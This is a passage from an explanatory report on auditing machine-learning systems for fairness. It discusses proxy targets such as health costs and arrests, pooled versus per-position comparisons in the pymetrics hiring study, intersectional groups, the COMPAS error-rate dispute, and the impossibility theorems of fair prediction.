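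The researchers simulated a system with no gap in health by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation swapped patients according to how ill they actually turned out to be, which no working system knows in advance. It did not change the target or retrain anything, so *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) misreports the finding when it presents 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

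To test the effect of changing the target, the researchers trained three models of their own that differed only in their target, then tested them on patients left out of the training data. Each row of this table describes the 3% of patients whom one model scored highest.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
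| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

(The first row is the researchers' own cost model, so its Black share differs from the commercial system's 17.7%.)

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubles the Black share. The model becomes worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, but all three models predict every outcome reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at predictive quality would have had little reason to worry about which outcome to choose.

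Doctors made many of the final decisions but corrected very little. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have produced 26.9%.

### Arrests as a record of crime

The hospital's files showed how ill people were, but courts have no comparable record of who commits crimes. COMPAS predicts arrests, which depend partly on what people do and partly on where police look for crime.

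Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, 300 of whom will commit a crime. The police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 200 of its 300 offenders. In the second they arrest 100. They never arrest an innocent person. A model predicts arrests perfectly, flagging exactly those 200 people in the first neighbourhood and those 100 in the second.

| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
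|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, judged on arrests | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate, judged on crimes | 33% | 67% |
| Share of residents flagged | 20% | 10% |

When arrests are the label, the model makes no errors, so it satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity. But it flags twice as many people in the first neighbourhood as in the second, although the same number offend in each. Demographic parity does not depend on the label, so it does reveal a gap. The developer can reply, however, that the base rates differ in the arrest records.

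The problem does not show up in the error rates because the test data come from the same police records as the training data. Passi and Barocas argue that in such cases nobody can tell when the model is making a mistake. Adding more arrest records of the same kind would not help.

Researchers who validate these tools have therefore focused on arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the same substitution for records of a defendant's past. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime also varies with the offender's race. A court that switches to arrests for violent crime still has to find out how large the skew is in its own area and which group it disadvantages.

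### The policy inside a target

Choosing what to predict can be a policy decision, even when the records are perfect. Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs in order to enrol. At some of them, $20,000 would pay a poor student's full tuition for a year. Split into four $5,000 discounts, the same money can attract four richer students who each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, bringing in $240,000 over four years. The university could instead look for the most diverse intake that would reach a certain graduation rate. As long as it predicts responses to discounts, its money will tend to go to wealthier applicants, even if the predictions are equally accurate for every group.

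Wang, Kapoor and colleagues make this complaint about a whole class of systems, which they call predictive optimization. These systems use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, and an institution bases a decision about that person on the prediction. Choosing what to predict is a political decision that few people examine. The method nevertheless seems to "remove politics from policymaking" because the rule appears to come from patterns in the data.

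They contrast this with the way the United States rationed COVID-19 vaccines. A model could have ranked everyone by their risk of dying, but officials used categories, such as health workers, older people and essential workers. Health workers were vaccinated early partly because they were at high risk and partly as a reward for having put themselves in danger. A prediction of mortality would leave out the second reason. The public could also understand the categories and argue about them.

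The institution may not have chosen the target itself. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that government agencies that buy a system often fail to see that they are handing policy decisions to its developer. COMPAS, for example, is the product of a private company.

Officials who write rules can be just as evasive about their goals. Johnson and Zhang, who favour prediction, argue that governments rarely state the goals of such rules precisely and that interest groups lobby to have their own category added, as Wang, Kapoor and colleagues themselves report. A target variable is at least definite enough to criticise. This is a fair defence of prediction where the institution publishes the target and its reasons for choosing it, but not where a vendor keeps them secret. It also leaves open whether an institution should be predicting people's futures at all.

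### How one team arrived at a credit score

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* describes a large American company, which it calls DataVector, where one of its authors worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. A DataVector subsidiary collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car, and sold them to dealers as "leads". It wanted to improve the quality of these leads.

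The business team decided that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance. Dealers had different criteria, so the team planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to finance them. But few dealers had shared their past decisions, so the team used credit scores instead, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads and only as ranges. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financed, so the team redefined a good lead as someone with a score above 500. Many people were in the range from 476 to 525, so the team couldn't tell which side of the cutoff they were on, and the model did little better than chance. The company eventually halted the project.

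Under the matching plan, most people would have had some chance of reaching a dealer, but the system would have learned whatever prejudices had shaped the dealers' past decisions. Under the credit-score plan, people with scores below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even one who would have lent to them, but dealers might have started to consider customers they used to turn away. Passi and Barocas do not think either plan is obviously fairer. They report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice, which depended far more on what data the team had and what more data would cost.

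This was one unsuccessful project, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in others at the company. If it had succeeded, an auditor could have compared the finished model's error rates between groups, but could not have learned about the matching plan from those rates.

### What it takes to catch a bad target

Defenders of auditing can point out that Obermeyer and colleagues used statistics to expose the problem with predicting cost. Their main test compared two groups, much as other bias metrics do, and it led to a repair. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the system. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

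This is good evidence that metrics can sometimes reveal a bad target. But the critics are right that a metric can't do so if the auditor computes it only against the target itself.

Some audit methods already examine the choice of target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for medicine, includes a question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests testing whether a target predicts related outcomes, known as its predictive validity. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* applies a target-comparison tool to the hospital case and reports that data on 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased target.

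All of these methods require a second measure to compare the target with. Researchers outside a company usually see only its system's output, but Obermeyer and colleagues had both the scores and the input data, and knew that the target was cost. Most importantly, they could link each score to the same patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure, which gave them a measure closer to the hospital's aim. They also had to check that the care programme had not changed patients' health enough to distort the comparison.

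Whether the second measure is "closer" depends on the programme's aim. The researchers accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since the programme exists partly to save money. If that were its only purpose, the system would have passed the relevant test. They argue for using illness because such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises. But a chronic condition appears in the records only after someone has diagnosed it, so their count probably understates illness among people who get less care. If so, the real gap was wider than the one they found. Neither cost nor illness shows who would benefit most from extra nursing, though health systems assume the sickest would.

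Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit of an important system to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why they thought the proxy represented the aim. An auditor can ask for this record even when no second measure of the aim exists, as with the Allegheny tool. The county has records of referrals and foster placements, but Wang, Kapoor and colleagues point out that nobody can collect data on which children suffer maltreatment. An auditor can therefore report how well the score predicts foster placement for Black and white families, but not how well it predicts maltreatment.

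## Choosing the groups and the level at which to compare them

Suppose a company recruits for warehouse jobs and finance jobs. For each kind of job, 500 people from group X and 500 from group Y apply.

| | Selected from X | Selected from Y | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
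| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule when an auditor looks at them separately, but the groups have equal selection rates when the auditor adds the jobs together.

Pooling departments can also produce a gap that no single department shows. In the 1970s the graduate school at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, a ratio of just under 0.8. The gap vanished when researchers looked at each department separately, and in some departments women did slightly better, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* Women had applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, which Weinberger defines in *Simpson's Paradox and Tests of Racial Discrimination* as an association that reverses, emerges or disappears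 when the population is divided into parts.

Both cases follow from one formula. For any group,

pooled selection rate = sum over all jobs of (share of the group's applications that go to the job × the group's selection rate in that job).

In the invented company, the two groups apply to the same jobs in the same proportions, but the company selects them at different rates. At Berkeley, departments admitted men and women at about equal rates, but men and women applied to those departments in different proportions. A pooled rate combines selection rates with application patterns, so an auditor can't tell from it whether a gap comes from how an institution treats its applicants or from where they apply.

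### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, showed how much the level of comparison matters in a real hiring system. They obtained about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened all the applications.

Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as planning ability and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics's database. In the version the researchers analysed, pymetrics recommends everyone who scores above 0.5. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for any employer to read.

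The vendor tries to remove bias from each model, and its own researchers had earlier found no gap large enough to attract a regulator's attention. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. They then examined each position separately and counted adverse impact against a group if the position failed the four-fifths rule for that group and the gap was statistically significant.

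| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to white rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 | 0.82% |

If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the rate of the group with the highest rate, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for a general audience, reports that 26% of Black *applicants* applied to flagged positions, but that figure is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one flagged position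 is 30.7%.

Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some statistically significant gaps by chance, so the researchers applied a standard correction for multiple tests. Without it, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. They add that the uncorrected number may matter as much in practice, since a regulator could investigate any employer with a bad ratio.

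In Smith's interview *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, compares the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. But only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so sharp reversals were probably rare. The pooled rate seems to have hidden the worst positions mainly by averaging them with many that had small gaps. Grouping the positions by occupation revealed little more. The average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants across just eight positions.

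An employer that buys a screening tool needs to know how it affects the people who apply there, and US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. A vendor could still defend the pooled figure as the right measure of its overall effect on Black applicants, but people apply to employers, not to vendors. The official worked example for New York City's audit law nevertheless appears to merge a vendor's data across employers.

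The study leaves the later steps of a discrimination case open. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so they could not tell whether the work justified a gap or whether a less harmful model would have served as well. They also did not see whom the employers hired. Some of the positions may fall outside US law, since London is the most common city in the data. Stanford HAI's summary therefore goes further than the paper when it says that the system "discriminated". The paper notes that adverse impact does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

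The cause is also unknown. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures applicants' tolerance for risk by having them pop balloons, and she points out that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. The models also learn from each firm's current staff, who may not be very diverse.

### Following the applicant instead of the job

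Sorting the same records by person shows who gets rejected everywhere. Suppose someone applies to two positions with rejection rates of 40% and 50%. If the two decisions are independent, the chance of rejection from both is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated this baseline for the positions people had applied to, and compared it with how often people were actually rejected from all of them.

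However many applications people made, they were rejected from every position more often than the baseline rate. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. The 4% is only about 20 people, because 522 people made exactly ten applications. But more than half a million people made at least two, and chance cannot explain the excess across all of them.

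Part of the explanation is that the vendor stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for the next employer, so a second application within that time has little chance of a different outcome. In a few cases the same model also scores both applications, which rules out a different outcome, because 42 models served positions at more than one company.

To find out whether ordinary hiring has the same pattern, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the baseline accurately predicted the rate of repeated rejection. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to reject the same applicants. Real applicants differ in ability, and independent recruiters might also keep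 rejecting the same weak candidates. The study shows that rejections cluster when employers share a vendor, but not how much they would still cluster if each employer screened people in its own way.

Because a model always gives the same answer to the same input, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. When the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that person had actually applied to, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

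An audit that compares groups by race and sex does not detect exclusion that affects every race and both sexes in equal proportion. Some of the people excluded may still have a non-comparative complaint, which is one that does not depend on how others were treated.

### Combinations of traits

Comparing one trait at a time can conceal a gap in the same way as pooling jobs. Here a company has selected from four groups of 100 applicants:

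| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The ratio of selection rates is 1 between races and 1 between sexes, but the company selects Black women at only two thirds of the rate for Black men. To find this gap, an auditor has to compare intersectional groups, which are defined by more than one trait.

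In the pymetrics data, an auditor who checked only sex would have found adverse impact against women in 1.75% of positions, but the figure for Black women is 8.48%. An audit by race would still have revealed a problem, and Bommasani and colleagues report that the racial disparities were similar for men and women. Face recognition is a clearer case for checking combinations of groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers found that it worked less well on women than on men, less well on darker skin than on lighter, and especially poorly on dark-skinned women.

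The difficulty is that the groups multiply quickly. Two sexes, four races, three age bands and a yes-or-no entry for disability make 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 groups. If 1,000 people apply, that leaves an average of 21 in each. The uncertainty in a selection rate *s* measured on *n* people is roughly

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*).

For a selection rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 500 people and 21 points with 21 people. A group of 21 that the company treats exactly like everyone else could easily show a rate of 35%. Real groups also differ in size, so some of the 48 groups would contain two or three people, or nobody.

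Testing all the groups also creates false alarms. At the usual 5% level, 48 tests would flag two or three groups on average even if the system made no distinction between them. An auditor can correct for this, but the correction also hides some real gaps. In the pymetrics study, it cut the number of positions with adverse impact against Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6, and nobody can say how many of the other 40 were due to chance. To detect gaps affecting a small group more reliably, the auditor would have to collect extra cases from that group, since even a perfectly representative sample contains few of its members.

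The auditor has to choose a short list of combinations, preferably before seeing the results, because someone who searches through enough subgroups will nearly always find one that fails. Statistics can show which groups are large enough to test, but the reason to test Black women and not, say, left-handed men in their forties comes from what people know about how a society treats each group. Lily Hu makes the related point that an imperfect score may be calibrated for one pair of groups but not for all the groups a person belongs to.

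### Whether a mathematics degree is part of being a man

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the assumption, made so far in this report, that each applicant simply has a sex and a race that an auditor can read off a form. They argue that this mistake affects what an audit can conclude.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with a system that predicts who will be a good programmer. The system has no data on applicants' sex. It learns that people with mathematics degrees do well and favours them, and more men have such degrees because schools and families steer boys towards mathematics and girls away from it. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants have the degree, and the system selects only those 80 people. The selection rates are 60% for men and 20% for women, a ratio of 0.33. If the auditor instead compares men and women with the same qualifications,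 the gap disappears, because the system selects all mathematics graduates and no one else.

Researchers who favour the second comparison often draw a causal diagram with one arrow from sex to choice of degree, another from degree to selection, and a third directly from sex to selection. They define discrimination as the effect represented by the third arrow, and measure it by holding the degree constant and imagining a change in the applicant's sex. This method assumes that each arrow is a separate mechanism, so that altering one changes neither the others nor the meaning of "sex".

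Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption. They compare sex with being Catholic. It makes little sense to ask how Catholicism affects some outcome apart from the Pope, the Mass and the resurrection, because these are "constitutive" of Catholicism, meaning part of what it is, and not effects of it. An individual Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic, but if all Catholics started attending synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word would no longer refer to the same religion. They think that sex as a social category is likewise made up partly of expectations about who studies what, so holding the degree constant removes part of what the auditor wants to study.

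They argue for this by comparing sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is being irrational and unkind. Few people would consider this the same kind of wrong as rejecting women, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If schools started steering children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, and employers thought less of them, rejecting them would begin to resemble sex discrimination. Sex discrimination is therefore a distinctive wrong because of the same patterns that the diagram shows as separate effects and holds constant.

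The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two possible conclusions. The stronger one is that any metric that defines groups by a label in the data rests on a mistaken view of race and sex, so parity between the labelled groups is no evidence of fairness between real social groups. The more modest one is that such a metric depends on a disputed view of what race and sex are, which its users should state and defend.

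The strong conclusion goes too far. The auditor in the programming example needed only labels to find the ratio of 0.33, which was enough to show that something needed explaining. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves rely on such a count when they say that more people classed as male apply to mathematics departments. Under disparate-impact law, a court also starts from the unadjusted gap and then asks whether the job requires the degree, so it does not have to settle whether the degree is part of being a man.

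It is harder to avoid the modest conclusion that empirical tests of discrimination are possible but that each needs a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* takes this position. An auditor who reports "no gap after adjusting for qualifications" has made a judgment, not drawn from the data, that differences in qualifications are not the employer's responsibility. The same problem arises when a bank compares Black and white borrowers with equal incomes.

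Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams that show which social facts make up a category, but they give auditors no test for deciding whether a particular fact belongs to that category. They also accept that acting on a feature of sex is not always wrong. An employer who wants programmers to know mathematics may be acting on sex in their sense and still be treating people fairly.

### Changing the name on a résumé

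In an American experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned résumés names that readers associate with Black or white people, and the name affected how many callbacks a résumé received. If race cannot be separated from the rest of a person's life, it may seem unclear what the experiment measured.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that the experimenters changed a *signal* of race and did not need to change anyone's race. He is answering an earlier article by Kohler-Hausmann, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, but his reply also applies to the later paper. Kohler-Hausmann imagined a society where Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. She argued that an anthropologist who studied the effect of capes would miss the point, since people defer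 to the rank and not to the cape. Weinberger agrees that people defer to the rank, but argues that putting a cape on a commoner and watching who steps aside is still a good test of whether people treat the two ranks differently. The test works because the cape reliably indicates a Royal outside the experiment, and it requires no theory of what royalty is.

He also thinks the law needs some way to separate a person's race from everything else about them. An employer may generally reject a candidate out of dislike, but not because of race. If changing a person's race meant changing everything about them, nobody could tell which of these reasons was behind a rejection.

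Weinberger acknowledges that the method fails in some cases. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a woman performed Donald Trump's part and a man performed Hillary Clinton's, with the same words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than they had liked the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People read a smile differently on a man, so this reaction doesn't show that Clinton's sex made no difference. A fairer test would have to change the smiling too, then other gestures, with no obvious place to stop. Job interviews present the same problem. The method works best when one isolated signal carries the information, as a name does on paper.

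A company can therefore audit a résumé screener by swapping names, and a change in the score is good evidence that the system responds to race or sex. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that it does not, because the programming system above would pass this test although it selects three times as many men. The pymetrics games are even harder to test this way because applicants never give the system a name. If race affects the result, it does so through many small differences in how people play, and no one has a list of which differences to change.

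Weinberger's reply also requires a moral judgment about what to hold constant. He says that ignoring the path through qualifications rests on a "substantive normative assumption" that an employer who considers qualifications is not thereby discriminating. On this point his view is close to the modest conclusion.

### When nobody has recorded race

All these comparisons require the auditor to know who belongs to which group, but often the auditor doesn't. In the pymetrics data, race is missing for 60% of applicants and gender for 52%, partly because each employer decides whether the vendor may ask. The options for race also follow US government categories, which may not suit applicants in other countries.

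Bommasani and colleagues left out any position where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so the comparison for Black applicants covers 772 of the 1,746 positions. They did not try to guess the race of applicants who had not reported it, and had no names to guess from. They expect their totals to understate the problem, because they did not count some affected people and positions.

That is reasonable for the totals, but the rates could be wrong in either direction if people who report their race differ from people who don't. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups answer the question, and the system selects 50 from each, so the ratio of selection rates is 1. Another 100 from each group leave the question blank, and the system selects 60 of these from the first group and 20 from the second. The true rates are then 55% and 35%, a ratio of 0.64, but no one could detect this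 disparity from the answered forms alone.

An auditor can at least report how many people the comparison leaves out and whether the system selects them at a different rate from the rest. Here it selects 50% of those who answered and 40% of those who didn't, which is a reason to distrust the clean result. Employers have little incentive to collect the missing data, because they won't have to explain a bad ratio if they never ask about race. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make vendors less willing to share data and collect demographic information, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

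## Choosing between metrics that conflict

Even after an auditor has chosen a target, a list of groups and a level of comparison, two metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. The best-known case is the COMPAS score. In 2016 ProPublica called it biased against Black defendants and its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), denied this, but ProPublica's own figures support both claims.

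### One table, two verdicts

In Broward County, Florida, most people entering jail answer a COMPAS questionnaire. The software gives them a score from 1 to 10, which the county mainly uses to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the scores came from 137 questions and that Northpointe would not disclose the exact calculation. Equivant later objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those questions concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

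For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and used court and jail records to find out who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted as flagged anyone with a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
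| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of flagged people arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the two error rates. Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that a flag meant roughly the same thing for both races, and argued that predictive parity was the right test. ProPublica replied that this test reflected the point of view of the company's customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to a defendant whom the score wrongly marks as a future criminal.

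Both sides were describing the same 805 Black defendants, who were flagged but not arrested again. They make up 37% of flagged Black defendants, which is what a judge reading the score needs to know, and 45% of Black defendants who were not arrested again, which is what matters to someone who will stay out of trouble. For white defendants, the corresponding figures are 41% and 23%.

The gap in false positive rates is fairly robust. When ProPublica flagged only people with scores of 8 or more, the rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the last row of the table but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates.

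The principle of treating like cases alike does not settle the dispute, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. According to *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green 2021), this is because equal error rates give similar treatment to people who go on to do the same thing, whereas predictive parity expresses the idea that people who are equally *likely* to do it should get similar treatment.

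### Why the error rates had to differ

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses arithmetic to show that no adjustment to COMPAS could have fully satisfied both sides.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them have the outcome. The system misses a share FNR (the false negative rate) and correctly flags the rest, which is *pN* × (1 − FNR) people. Let PPV, short for positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who have the outcome. There are then (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

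FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the second and third factors are the same for both groups. If the base rates differ, an imperfect system that flags anyone correctly must then have different false positive rates for the two groups.

Group A here is the 1,000 hospital patients from the first example. Group B is another 1,000 patients, fewer of whom fall ill.

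| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 75% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

For group A the identity gives 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.05, a difference that can arise without anyone being prejudiced.

In the hospital, the higher rate only means that healthy patients in group A are more likely to get nursing they don't need. If a court used the same system to decide who goes to jail, people who would not have reoffended would be four times as likely to be jailed if they belonged to group A.

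The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS gap the base rates can explain. The factor *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate, is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. A score with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates would therefore still have wrongly flagged Black defendants at 1.63 times the white rate. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.91, because COMPAS missed a smaller share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants. Northpointe could not have kept predictive parity and avoided every imbalance in error rates, but the imbalance could have been different.

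Chouldechova lists the options. A developer can equalize any two of the three quantities and let the third differ.

| What differs | False positive rate (A / B) | False negative rate (A / B) | PPV (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% / 5% | 40% / 40% | 75% / 75% |
| False negative rate | 5% / 5% | 85% / 40% | 75% / 75% |
| PPV | 20% / 20% | 40% / 40% | 75% / 43% |

The second row is bad for group A because the hospital would overlook 85% of the group's sick patients. Chouldechova found the same problem in the COMPAS data. Lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one at equal PPV would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again. In the third row, the system wrongly flags 160 people in group B instead of 40, and group A is no better off.

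She thinks unequal PPVs may be the best choice in some cases, and setting a different threshold for each race is one way to produce them. Her reason is what happens to people after they get a score. Suppose a flag means 30 days in jail and no flag means none. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants would spend on average 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants (30 × (0.4485 − 0.2345)). But according to Green, US anti-discrimination law would generally bar a reformer from giving up predictive parity to improve another metric.

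### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result, about scores instead of flags. They set three conditions: the score must be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

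The core of the proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. (Ten people with a score of 0.7 contribute 7 to the total, and 7 of them have it.) Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which means that *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

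The last two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, *x* has to equal 1 − *y* in the first group and a quarter of 1 − *y* in the second. Both equations hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they do not guarantee that a given system meets them. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would always meet them, but that score would be useless. A court also cannot avoid the theorem by going back to human judgment. The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it applies equally to a judge who estimates each defendant's risk.

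### What the theorem leaves open

Researchers soon began to call this result the "impossibility of fairness". Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, object that the result only shows that three particular statistics cannot be perfectly balanced, and that calling this an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They worry that if fairness is called impossible, a developer can treat every outcome as equally legitimate and stop thinking about the moral question. In their view, the theorem shows that there are no easy answers, but there may still be right ones.

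They are right about the name, because meeting the theorem's conditions does not make a system fair. The hypothetical model that predicts arrests perfectly falls under one of the theorem's exceptions, so it meets all three conditions, yet it flags twice as many people in one of two neighbourhoods with equal crime. The theorem also doesn't show that a system is unfair if it fails one of them, because it doesn't establish which of them fairness requires. The mathematicians did not claim otherwise, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

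The objection still leaves a conflict for anyone who has reasons to want both properties. A judge needs a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant, and a defendant can reasonably ask not to face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged because of race. Green's own answer is to look beyond the decision to the inequalities that precede it and the harm that follows.

### Coming close on all three

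Few auditors would insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV each differ between two groups by up to a fixed amount, then used a computer to count the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity. With no tolerance, they found 3,640 solutions, all with equal base rates. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, they found 199,314. With 5 points, there were still many solutions as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

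This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Bell and colleagues show how loose these approximations can be.

The COMPAS base rates are 12 points apart, which is close enough that a score could, on paper, keep the gap between groups to 5 points or less on all three metrics. Its false positive rates could be 27% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, its false negative rates 55% and 50%, and its PPVs 64% and 59%. But this score would miss 55% of the Black defendants who were later arrested, about twice the share that COMPAS missed. A tolerance in percentage points can also allow a large ratio. False positive rates of 2% and 6% would pass a 5-point tolerance, although one is three times the other,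 and ProPublica's complaint was about a ratio.

Bell and colleagues then examined 16 prediction tasks in five real datasets, looking in each for a selection of people that kept all three gaps within the limits, with a PPV of at most 70%. In New York census data on employment, they found one that worked for all racial groups at once, whatever share of people they selected. In the results of a Ukrainian-language exam, they found none that worked for both sexes, even though the base rates were only 6 points apart, at 4% for girls and 11% for boys. The identity explains this because it depends on the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and when an outcome is rare, a small gap in percentage points can mean a large ratio between two groups' odds. The boys' odds were 2.7 times the girls', compared with a ratio of 1.63 in the COMPAS data.

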